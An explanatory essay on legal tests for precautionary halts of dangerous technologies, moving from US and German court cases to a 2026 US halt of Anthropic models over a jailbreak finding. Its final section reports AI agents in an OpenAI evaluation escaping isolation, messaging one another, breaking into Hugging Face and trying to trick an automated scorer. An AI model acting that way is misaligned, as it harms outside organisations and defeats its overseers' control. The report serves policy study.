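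The EPA reaffirmed its refusal in December 1972. It changed its mind in August 1974, after a year of hearings had produced new evidence, and suspended both chemicals that autumn, almost four years after the group's request. The evidence was mainly tumours in laboratory animals. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Environmental Defense Fund v. EPA* (1975), the D.C. Circuit upheld the suspension and repeated that a substantial likelihood of serious harm to health was enough. The following year it upheld a halt to two related insecticides, heptachlor and chlordane. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Environmental Defense Fund v. EPA* (1976) reports that the judges in that case required the manufacturer to prove its product safe once the EPA had made an initial showing of hazard.

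These rulings are probably the clearest example of US courts approving a halt because of test results. But the law they applied already made manufacturers responsible for proving safety, and a company whose product needs no registration does not have to give the government that proof.

*Forsham v. Califano* (1977) was the first court challenge to the drug power. Phenformin, a diabetes pill, sometimes caused lactic acidosis, a build-up of acid in the blood that killed about half of those who developed it. On 25 July 1977 Joseph Califano, then the secretary responsible for health, suspended the drug. Seven doctors and six patients sued to keep it on sale.

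The FDA estimated that lactic acidosis killed between 0.125 and 2 of every 1,000 users each year, or between four and 60 people a month. The ordinary procedure for withdrawing the drug would take six to twelve months, during which 10 to 700 people might die. The trial judge Corcoran's *Memorandum and Order* did not object to that wide range. It adopted Leventhal's reading of an imminent hazard and held that disagreement between respectable scientists did not make the decision arbitrary. The doctors argued that the matter could not be urgent because much of the data was old. Corcoran answered that the FDA had only recently worked out how large the risk was.

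He also accepted Califano's decision to give pharmacies 90 days to stop general sales and to keep the drug available to a few patients who needed it. On this view, an emergency halt can happen in stages and allow exceptions.

Phenformin's hazard was already partly observable, since doctors had watched patients die and Norway and Canada had taken the drug off the market. The death rate was still uncertain. The ruling is therefore good authority for acting on rough numbers, but weaker authority for acting before anyone has been hurt.

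### A risk without a proven victim

Reserve Mining Company crushed iron ore at Silver Bay, Minnesota, and had been washing the waste into Lake Superior since 1955, at about 67,000 tons a day. The federal government sued in 1972 over water pollution. The next year the case turned to cancer, because fibres much like asbestos from the waste had reached the air of Silver Bay and the drinking water of Duluth. After a 139-day trial, the judge closed the plant on 20 April 1974 because he believed that it endangered thousands of people and that the company was refusing a workable alternative. Two days later the Eighth Circuit, the regional appeals court, let the plant reopen while the court considered the case.

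Nobody could say how large the danger was. Asbestos workers died of cancer at three to four times the expected rate, but they had breathed far more fibres than the residents. Scientists could not measure the residents' exposure reliably and did not know what level was safe. A study of tissue from long-time Duluth residents who had died found virtually no fibres from the plant. But asbestos cancers take at least 20 years to appear and the plant had been running for 19, so the lack of patients was weak evidence of safety.

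In *Reserve Mining Company v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1975), the Eighth Circuit held that the company's discharges posed a health risk serious enough for a court to order an end to them, even though harm was not more likely than not. Because the danger was not imminent, the court did not close the plant at once. It told Reserve to cut its air emissions promptly and gave it a reasonable time to start dumping its waste on land or shut down. Resources' *Compromise on Taconite* noted that the plant produced 12 percent of the country's iron ore, and that the court did not think the uncertain danger justified the economic damage of a sudden closure. Reserve kept dumping waste in Lake Superior until 1980.

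The judges thus used the strength of the evidence to decide both whether to act and which remedy to choose. They took part of their reasoning from a dissent in a leaded petrol case that another court was still deciding.

The Clean Air Act let the EPA regulate fuel additives whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". In 1973 the agency told refiners to reduce the lead in petrol in stages. By 1979 the average could be no more than 0.5 grams per gallon, according to Judge Wilkey's dissent in *Ethyl Corp. v. Environmental Protection Agency*. People also took in lead from food, water and paint, and the EPA could not show that exhaust fumes alone had made anyone ill. Ethyl Corporation, which made the additive, sued. In January 1975 a panel of the D.C. Circuit struck down the rule, reasoning that the only convincing proof of future harm was harm that had already occurred.

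Judge J. Skelly Wright argued in dissent that a regulator cannot judge the probability of harm apart from its size, so a lower probability is enough when the possible harm is worse. The full D.C. Circuit adopted his position in March 1976 in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency*. On this reading, a pollutant can endanger people before it injures anyone. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Precautionary Controls* (1976) noted the close vote and the deep division among the judges. In 1977 Congress settled the point for the Clean Air Act by changing the wording to cover pollution that officials could "reasonably" expect to endanger health. The lead rule required a gradual reduction and gave refiners years to adapt, so the ruling does not establish that the same evidence would have supported a sudden ban.

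The Supreme Court restricted precautionary regulation in the Benzene case, *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980). Benzene causes leukaemia at high exposures. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cut the permitted level in factory air from 10 parts per million to 1. It had little evidence of harm at the old limit, but its policy was to assume that no exposure to a carcinogen is safe and to require the lowest level that industry could achieve.

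The Court struck down the new limit, though no opinion won a majority. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for four justices, held that OSHA first had to find that workers faced a significant risk under the old limit. He wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water is plainly insignificant, but that a reasonable person might well act on a one-in-a-thousand chance that regularly breathing petrol vapour will be fatal.

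Stevens required OSHA to show that a significant risk was more likely than not, which is much easier than showing that death is more likely than not. If a regulator has good evidence that each of a million workers runs a one-in-a-thousand risk of death, it should expect 1,000 deaths, even though each worker will almost certainly survive. Stevens did not demand scientific certainty, and he allowed OSHA to make cautious assumptions, but the agency had to estimate the risk. OSHA did so in 1987 and adopted the 1-part limit after all.

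The Benzene ruling interprets one workplace statute, so it does not bind the FAA or the NRC when they use emergency powers. But agencies and judges have treated it as a warning against acting on the unsupported claim that any exposure might be harmful.

### What judges leave to the experts

An agency that halts a technology over a latent hazard is making a prediction, and judges rarely know enough to check it. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), the Supreme Court unanimously allowed the NRC to tell its licensing boards to assume that buried nuclear waste would never leak. The Court reasoned that the agency was making predictions at the frontiers of science, where a court should generally be "at its most deferential".

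This deference can prevent a halt as easily as support one. An environmental group lost its case when the court deferred to the NRC's prediction that a hazard would be negligible. In 1972, Leventhal likewise accepted the EPA's view that insecticides in the soil posed no immediate danger.

From 1984, under the *Chevron* doctrine, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. The Supreme Court ended this in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), requiring judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. It left in place deferential review of an agency's factual findings and policy choices, and in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) it repeated the *Baltimore Gas* rule that courts should be most deferential to an agency's predictive and scientific judgements. A judge today would therefore decide independently whether "imminent" can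 mean a year away, but would largely defer to the agency on whether serious harm is likely within that year.

Some of the older rulings could look less secure as a result. In the leaded-gasoline case, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), the judges gave "substantial deference" to the EPA's own reading of the Act. But the Court said in *Loper Bright* that it was not reopening past decisions that had relied on *Chevron*, and the Act's 1977 wording also supports the *Ethyl* ruling. Leventhal's reading of "imminent hazard" was the court's own. The change would hurt an agency most if it tried to apply an old statute to a technology that Congress had never considered, because courts would not defer to its view of whether the statute applied.

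### The Biblis ruling

In a rare case, a German court ruled against a precautionary halt. On 18 March 2011, a week after the Fukushima accident began, the state of Hesse ordered the utility RWE to keep its two Biblis reactors off for three months. The federal government had agreed on such a pause with the states that had old reactors. Hesse relied on a clause of the Atomic Energy Act that lets regulators act when rules are broken or when radiation could endanger people. RWE complied with the order but challenged it in court.

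The Higher Administrative Court of Hesse ruled on 27 February 2013 that the order was unlawful for two kinds of reasons. The procedural fault was that the state's environment ministry had not formally heard RWE before issuing it. The ministry could have fixed this by inviting the company to comment, and if this had been the only fault, the same order issued a few days later might have stood.

The other fault was a lack of evidence. An earthquake and a tsunami had wrecked reactors in Japan, but the ministry had not established a breach or a danger at Biblis that met the conditions of the Act. It had also failed to judge properly for itself whether a three-month stop was the right response. A hearing would not have supplied the missing facts. In December 2013 the Federal Administrative Court refused to allow an appeal, and RWE then claimed about €235 million in damages. The ruling could not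 reopen the plant, because parliament had closed it permanently by statute in the summer of 2011.

The NRC in 1979 and the Belgian regulator had evidence about the reactors they halted, whereas Hesse had evidence about reactors elsewhere. The court required a reason that applied to Biblis, though not an accident there.

### Suing over harm that has not happened

A regulator with licensing power can halt a technology first and defend the decision later, whereas a citizen who fears the same technology must first convince a judge and faces several obstacles that the regulator does not.

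To bring a case at all, a plaintiff must have standing. Under the US Constitution, this requires a concrete, personal injury that has already happened or is imminent. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers and journalists feared that the government would intercept their calls with foreign contacts. The Supreme Court ruled five to four that they lacked standing because the feared injury was not "certainly impending" and depended on a chain of guesses about what officials and judges would do. In some cases the Court has also accepted a "substantial risk" of harm, so plaintiffs do not always have to show that the injury is certainly impending.

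A numerical estimate of risk can help a plaintiff get into court. In a 2006 case about a gas that damages the ozone layer, the Natural Resources Defense Council showed that the EPA's rule would give each person a lifetime risk of skin cancer of roughly one in 200,000. The D.C. Circuit let the group sue because it could expect two to four of its nearly half a million members to fall ill. The group then lost on the merits. Few people who fear an unprecedented disaster could calculate their risk this way.

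The plaintiff must then show that the defendant is probably breaking some law, because danger alone is not a legal claim. To stop the activity before trial, the plaintiff must also meet the test of *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), a case about naval sonar and whales off southern California. The lower courts had restricted the Navy's exercises partly because irreparable harm was possible. The Supreme Court held that irreparable harm must be likely, and that the judge must weigh it against the defendant's interests and the public's.

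The evidence in *Winter* was much like evidence of a latent hazard. The Navy pointed to 40 years of training in the area without a documented sonar injury to a marine mammal. But its own assessment had predicted hundreds of physical injuries, mostly to beaked whales, as Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg stressed in dissent. The majority did not decide which was right, because it thought the need to train sailors would outweigh the harm even if the plaintiffs had proved it.

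Citizens also cannot easily force a regulator to act. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that courts presumptively cannot review an agency's refusal to enforce the law. The Environmental Defense Fund could challenge the EPA's refusal in 1972 because courts had read the pesticide statute to allow it. State governments have more room to sue on behalf of their residents, as California has done in its case against OpenAI.

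### A dangerous-capability evaluation under these tests

No US agency licenses AI models as the NRC licenses reactors, so these legal tests apply to AI only by analogy. When the Commerce Department acted against a model over a test finding, it used an export-control order, and the EU and California have their own AI laws. Suppose a regulator did license frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose ones, and held all the powers above. A developer reports that its new model broke into a simulated electricity company's network in 12 of 40 attempts, with its safeguards (the measures that stop it from giving dangerous help) switched off by the testers. The public has been using the model with safeguards on for a month, and nobody has reported an attack.

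A judge would want to know how likely a real attack is while the normal licensing procedure runs. One can estimate it roughly:

expected attacks = people who try × share who get past the safeguards × success rate in the test × share of real networks as weak as the simulated one

The evaluation supplies only the success rate against a simulated network, which was 30%. If 200 people try in a year, 5% of them get past the safeguards, and one real network in ten is as weak as the simulated one, the expected number of successful attacks is 0.3, and the chance of at least one is about one in four. If somebody publishes a universal jailbreak, a method that reliably makes the model ignore its safeguards, all 200 get through. The expected number then rises to six, and at least one successful attack is almost certain. If the safeguards stop all but one person in 200, the chance falls to about 3%.

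Based on the 40 attempts, the success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 45%. That uncertainty matters much less than the strength of the safeguards. The FDA's estimate for phenformin was just as imprecise, and the judge accepted it, but the FDA had counted real patients, while the number of would-be attackers here is a guess. Some of them would also have succeeded with other tools, and a careful estimate would leave those attacks out.

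| Test | Would the evaluation meet it? | Fact most likely to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe condition (aviation) | Probably, if the public version can do the same | Whether the safeguards hold |
| Adequate evidence (nuclear) | Probably, since a repeated test is more than a suspicion | Whether the result recurs in further tests |
| Imminent hazard (drugs) | Uncertain | The chance of an attack during the proceedings |
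| Imminent hazard (pesticides) | Harder | The model's benefits, and whether a narrower limit would do |
| Significant risk (Benzene) | Not by itself | An estimate of the risk the model adds |
| Likely irreparable harm (private plaintiff) | Probably not | Whether an attack on this plaintiff is likely |

No court has put a number on "substantial likelihood", so the middle rows are guesses about how judges would react. Wright's reasoning in the lead case would help the regulator, because a long blackout could kill many people, which would justify acting on a lower probability. The pesticide test would help the developer, because millions of people might be using the model for ordinary work. Leventhal asked the EPA to consider limits short of a ban, and a judge could likewise ask why the regulator had not required the developer to disable only the cyber functions.

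Under the Biblis ruling, a regulator that halted one company's AI model because a rival's had misbehaved in a test would be in Hesse's position, unless it could show that the two models shared the fault. The FAA did this for the MD-10 and DC-10 in 2025 by pointing to similar engine attachments. AI models from different companies may share training methods and weaknesses, but a regulator would need tests of the second model to prove it.

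A judge who weighs benefits against harm would also ask whether a halt would still work. If the developer runs the model only on its own servers, it can withdraw the model within hours. If it has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, anyone who has downloaded them can keep using it. An order would then stop new downloads and the developer's own service, but the attackers would keep their copies, and the regulator would struggle to argue that the halt prevented the harm it had predicted.

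## What happened when the US government stopped an AI model over a test finding?

No US agency licenses AI models, so officials who wanted to stop one in June 2026 used export-control law, which governs what American companies may send abroad. They acted because researchers had got past some of the model's safeguards in a test. The model had been on the market for three days, and neither side pointed to an attack that had used the researchers' method. The halt lasted 18 days.

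### Three days on the market

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 can find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. The company therefore gave Mythos 5 only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defending computer systems. It released Fable 5, which had much stronger safeguards, to the public.

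The most important safeguards were classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each exchange and stop the model from answering when a request looks dangerous. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests too, so that a user who got slightly past the boundary would still be far from anything dangerous. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations joined company staff in attacking these safeguards for a combined thousands of hours in the weeks before launch. None of them found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic warned at launch that narrow jailbreaks, which unlock only a specific behaviour, were probably unavoidable for any developer.

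Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way past some of the safeguards. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to officials. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. Within hours the company had switched off both models for all customers worldwide, though its other models stayed available.

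### A licence requirement by private letter

The Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), usually changes its rules in public and takes comments. With an "is informed" letter, BIS instead privately tells one company that certain transactions now need a licence, effective immediately. Commerce had often used such letters to stop sales of computer chips to particular buyers in China, but never one as broad as the letter to Anthropic, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls it the first known US export control on a particular frontier model.

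Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter. He required Anthropic to obtain an "individually-validated license" before giving any foreign national access to either model, and he threatened criminal and civil penalties. He did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report that News Times (2026) reprinted. The requirement covered sending the models abroad, moving them between or within foreign countries, and releasing them to foreigners inside the United States. It would last until BIS sent another letter, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*.

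Anthropic could legally still serve foreigners if it obtained licences. But it had users all over the world and could not apply for a licence for each one, so the requirement was in effect a ban until the Commerce Department reversed its decision.

### Why a rule about foreigners stopped everyone

US export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. Sharing it with a French engineer in California, for example, counts as exporting it to France. Permanent residents are exempt, but visitors and workers on temporary visas are not. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees.

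Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. An internet address can suggest a user's location but not their nationality. Many requests also come through software that other companies have built on Claude, so Anthropic may not know who the user is. Even a check that wrongly admitted only one in 1,000 foreign users would have been risky. If a model had 50 million foreign users, the company would have made 50,000 unlicensed releases, any of which could bring a penalty.

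The halt for Americans was therefore a side effect of the order. Reddie notes that switching off the models for everyone may also have served a political purpose. A shutdown limited to foreigners would have drawn fewer complaints from American customers. Whatever the motive, Anthropic had only hours to find a narrower way to comply.

### The dispute over the evidence

Lutnick's letter contained no evidence, so outsiders had to piece together the government's case from later remarks. The fullest account came from David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, and is summarised by Rozenshtein (2026) in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, a commentary for the legal site Lawfare. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had demonstrated a jailbreak that enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". By his account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness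 or withdraw the model, Anthropic refused, and the government reluctantly imposed the export control as a last resort.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, faced questions about the order at a House hearing in July. He would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised concerns with the White House, but said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026). He said that officials had evaluated the risks of spreading the model, and that such assessments were the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. S&P Global's account of the hearing includes no findings from the evaluation. Kessler also said that other departments had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to.

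Anthropic said on 12 June that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a potential narrow jailbreak. It had, however, read a report it believed to be the basis of the order. According to the company, the report showed Fable 5 identifying a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a bypass.

In its account of 30 June, Anthropic added that Fable 5 had in one case written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. By then Anthropic had repeated the tests on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic also said that CAISI's researchers had tested the safeguards before and after the company improved them, and agreed that they were extraordinarily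 strong.

If the retests are right, the reported results gave an attacker nothing new. That does not settle how dangerous the bypass was, because Fable 5 has far greater abilities behind its safeguards than Haiku 4.5 does. The same exploit code might be near the limit of what Haiku 4.5 can do but well short of what Fable 5 can. Anthropic says the bypass worked only on harmless requests that the company had chosen to block as a precaution. To check this claim, an independent tester would need the Amazon report and permission to push the method as far as it would go.

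The accounts also differ on whether Anthropic refused to act. The company did not mention a request to fix or withdraw the model in either of its statements. Both sides could be describing the same conversations. Officials may have demanded a repair without giving written details, and Anthropic may have declined to withdraw a product over a problem it could not examine properly. If so, a written report a few days earlier might have prevented the halt.

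Officials may have had another motive. Some reports suggested they feared that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, points out that this claim came from a single source and that Anthropic said officials had never raised it. A rule based on nationality would address that fear better than it would address a jailbreak, which an American criminal could use just as easily.

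### Critics and defenders

HEAL Security reported that over 80 senior people in cybersecurity, some of them from Nvidia and Adobe, asked Lutnick in an open letter to lift the restrictions and supported Anthropic's view that officials had overstated the threat. On 18 June a group of House members also wrote to him. In their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), they said the order appeared to be "a significant new application of export control authorities" and warned that it raised questions for the wider AI industry. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Congress Demands Legal Justification for Fable 5 Export Controls in Bipartisan Letter* reports that members of both parties signed the letter and demanded the legal and technical basis for the order.

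Many commentators thought that the order would damage American interests even if the jailbreak was real. In *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, William Reinsch of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compared technological competition to a marathon and argued that running faster works better than tripping a rival. The R Street Institute, which favours free markets, said that the order had shown allies that Washington could cut off American models at any time for undisclosed reasons, which would encourage them to build their own. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, doubted that the United States had a unique capability to protect, since at least four competitors equalled it or came close.

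These arguments are about the drawbacks and usefulness of a halt, not about whether the hazard was real. A government could reasonably close one opening while others remain, especially if it thinks the others are smaller.

The export lawyer Dilyn Loveless set out the government's best argument in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, which is that the cautious response to a possible leak of cyber capabilities is to stop access first and settle the technical merits later. Nuclear regulators do much the same when they make an order immediately effective. But a reactor's owner can ask a hearing officer to decide whether the evidence is adequate, whereas Anthropic received no stated reasons that it could rebut.

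Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts. Days before the letter arrived, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay proposing that the government could block a model after a third party found unacceptable risks, with protection against political favouritism. Anthropic also argued that recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases if the same standard were applied to every company.

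The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, and the company was fighting that decision in court. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the export order as proof that cutting ties with Anthropic had been right. Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities. That makes it hard to tell how much of the order was due to the test result and how much to the quarrel.

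### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick cited a provision that lets the government place interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and a BIS regulation on military-intelligence uses by people from specified countries, including China and Russia. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the choice odd, because the order covered foreigners from every country and did not say which military-intelligence use the models would serve.

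It is less clear whether anyone had exported anything. When a user in Berlin sends Fable 5 a question, the model's weights stay on Anthropic's servers and only the answer crosses the border. BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology does not count as releasing it, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests many members thought existing law did not cover it.

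Commerce could reply that access to a model gives away some of its technology through distillation, in which a rival sends the model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing because the export rules do not treat sharing a program's machine-readable code with a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export, even though a determined engineer can work back from it to the original source code. Rozenshtein offers another theory, that an answer that helps someone build a cyberattack tool could itself be controlled information. That would be a reason to block dangerous answers, but a much weaker reason to block every use of the model.

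Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable 5 in its product, sued in Washington on 23 June and asked the court to vacate the order, The Next Web (2026) reported. The company argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under export law, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). It dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, from Spencer Fane, the law firm that had represented it.

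So no judge ruled on the order. After *Loper Bright*, Commerce could not have relied on judges to defer to its definition of an export. Its argument that the model was dangerous would have been stronger, because judges rarely second-guess predictions about national security. Congress has also exempted export-control decisions from the usual route for challenging agencies in court, so a plaintiff would have had to argue that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution. A court might never have considered how good the evidence was.

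### How the controls ended

Commerce first cleared Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that "certain trusted partners" could use it without a licence, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. About 100 organisations regained access, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Commerce had evaluated "diversion risks", the risk that the models would end up with the wrong people. Known organisations that defend critical infrastructure pose less of that risk than the general public. Fable 5, which had been open to the public, depended on the disputed safeguards and remained unavailable.

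Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier with the government's help. The company says the classifier blocks the reported method in more than 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless requests during ordinary programming. At a 99% block rate, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once if the attempts were independent. Real attempts are not independent, and Anthropic monitors for repeated abuse. The company also says the answers that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker, which matters more than the block rate.

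On 30 June Lutnick wrote that neither model needed a licence any longer, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic restored access the next day. Engadget, citing the Financial Times, reported that Lutnick wrote in the letter that the company had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively. He said publicly that officials had spent two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). He did not say what would bring the controls back.

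Anthropic promised to give government testers early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also promised to report significant jailbreaks quickly and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. It began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Governments and developers had no agreed way to compare such findings when Commerce acted.

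### GPT-5.6 and voluntary review

On 2 June, a week before Anthropic's launch, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. It told agencies to set up a voluntary system in which developers could give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose trusted early users. Anthropic says it worked closely with the government while officials developed this approach. Government testers had also helped attack Fable 5's safeguards before launch, but early testing alone did not prevent the dispute.

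The next case involved OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff on 24 June that the government had asked the company to release its next model, GPT-5.6, to a short list of trusted partners first. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reported that officials would approve access "customer by customer" during this preview. The request came out of talks with the White House's cyber and science offices, and Stan describes it as the first time Washington had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported that OpenAI released the model to government-approved partners on 26 June, the same day that Commerce partly cleared Mythos 5.

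OpenAI held back the general release on request, without an order. Stan says the worry was what such a capable model could do in the wrong hands, and mentions no jailbreak or failed test. The evidence was even further from an actual accident than in Anthropic's case. The halt was also less disruptive, because nobody lost a service they already used.

OpenAI's main competitor had just lost two products overnight, which must have made the request harder for OpenAI to refuse. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's process. That threat means the voluntary system is not entirely voluntary, though Kessler did not identify any law that requires companies to take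 part.

### A halt that needed little support

The Fable 5 case shows that a government can quickly halt an AI model because of a test result, without an accident. Commerce acted three days after the launch. By comparison, the FAA grounded the 737 MAX 135 days after the first crash, and the NRC issued its 1979 order over the faulty computer program five days after learning of the problem.

The government could act quickly partly because one cabinet secretary could sign the letter without a hearing, a vote in Congress or the consent of other departments. The halt is therefore poor evidence that a test result can win public or political support. Most of the organised reaction was critical, and the controls ended within three weeks. A longer halt, or one that needed a new law, would have had to survive that opposition.

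The halt also depended on how Anthropic runs its business. The company keeps its models on its own servers and could switch them off in an evening. The export rules generally exempt software that a company has already distributed widely, so publishing a model's weights might have put it beyond the order's reach, both legally and practically. A developer that could check nationality might have kept serving Americans, including any who wanted to misuse the jailbreak. A safety law would have to cover domestic users directly, and its supporters could not cite the June order as proof that courts would accept such a power.

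It is still unclear whether the halt was justified. The quick repair and restart are consistent with both a grave hazard that Anthropic fixed and a hazard that was trivial from the start. The NRC's 1979 reactor closures left the same uncertainty, although engineers could recalculate the loads and publish how many supports had needed work. The government has published no comparable finding to support its claim about a cyber weapon. Hoefer notes that CAISI already had the means to test frontier models, but that no published standard said which results should lead to which restrictions.

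## What did developers and governments halt after the AI incidents of 2026?

The US Commerce Department lifted its controls on Anthropic's models on 30 June 2026. Eight days later, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and reached the internet. An agent is an AI model that works through a task by itself, using tools such as a web browser. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without anyone having instructed them to attack it.

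OpenAI was running an evaluation called ExploitGym, which measures how well models find and exploit software flaws, and had switched off some safeguards to see what the models could do without them. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI attributed most of the activity to a research model it never meant to release, and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took credentials for its live systems and downloaded four private code repositories. They also changed code in a private repository, but the change never reached the live service. OpenAI said its own customers lost no data or service.

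METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, sent two staff members and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to OpenAI's offices for six days to investigate. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it into passing them.

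OpenAI decided which dates the investigators would cover and could remove non-public information from their report. The investigators did not check OpenAI's own account, which draws partly on their report, so the two only partly confirm each other.

### How the break-in came to light

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without identifying the attacker. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July a security alert at OpenAI pointed to unusual activity by its own agents, and on 20 July staff found that stolen credentials from their investigation matched ones Hugging Face had already replaced. OpenAI (2026) announced its part on 21 July.

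OpenAI had held internal findings about the same behaviour for weeks. In late May a team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that stopping it was unnecessary. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator access to an internal software service. They took the service offline, repaired it and resumed the cyber evaluations on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed some of the signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some of the signs could have led to an earlier response.

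Stopping only the 27 June run would probably not have prevented the break-in, because the agents found a new route even after the July repairs. To prevent it, OpenAI would have had to stop its cyber evaluations until somebody understood how the agents were communicating, and the people who had seen the messages in May were not handling the July alert. As with Convair and the DC-10 cargo door, the warning stayed inside the company, but at OpenAI the managers themselves did not know what their colleagues had seen.

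Other developers soon disclosed break-ins by their own models. OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to review 141,000 evaluation runs, and on 30 July it said that its Claude models had entered three organisations' systems without permission. It later found a fourth case. Meta disclosed on 5 August that its Muse model had hacked another company after an outside testing firm, Irregular, misconfigured an evaluation. In September Google said that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a test in May, but only after the Wall Street Journal asked, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Three of the four disclosures came after outsiders had published something or had begun to ask questions.

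The Hugging Face break-in did some harm and could have done much more, so it falls between an accident and a near miss. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI used the campaigners' term and called it a "warning shot" for itself and the world. One of the outside investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that it might be the last warning shot. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that a scientific panel set up by the UN General Assembly similarly concluded that stopping this incident gave no assurance that people could keep control of more capable systems.

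### Inquiries and a voluntary accord

In August, Pennsylvania joined a coalition of 15 states that asked OpenAI to be more open about the break-in (City & State PA, 2026). The Pennsylvania Attorney General's office said in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that the company had released an experimental model. But the model that did most of the damage was never on sale, and the danger came from testing it. The mistake is easy to make because regulators usually encounter a dangerous product after it has been sold.

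California went further, and by early September its attorney general, Rob Bonta, had opened an investigation of OpenAI, according to a summary of Politico's reporting in Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). Bonta already had some leverage over the company because it had signed a binding agreement when he cleared its corporate restructuring in 2025. The agreement included an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. Governor Gavin Newsom issued an executive order on AI in September, and Bonta's office served OpenAI with a subpoena in October.

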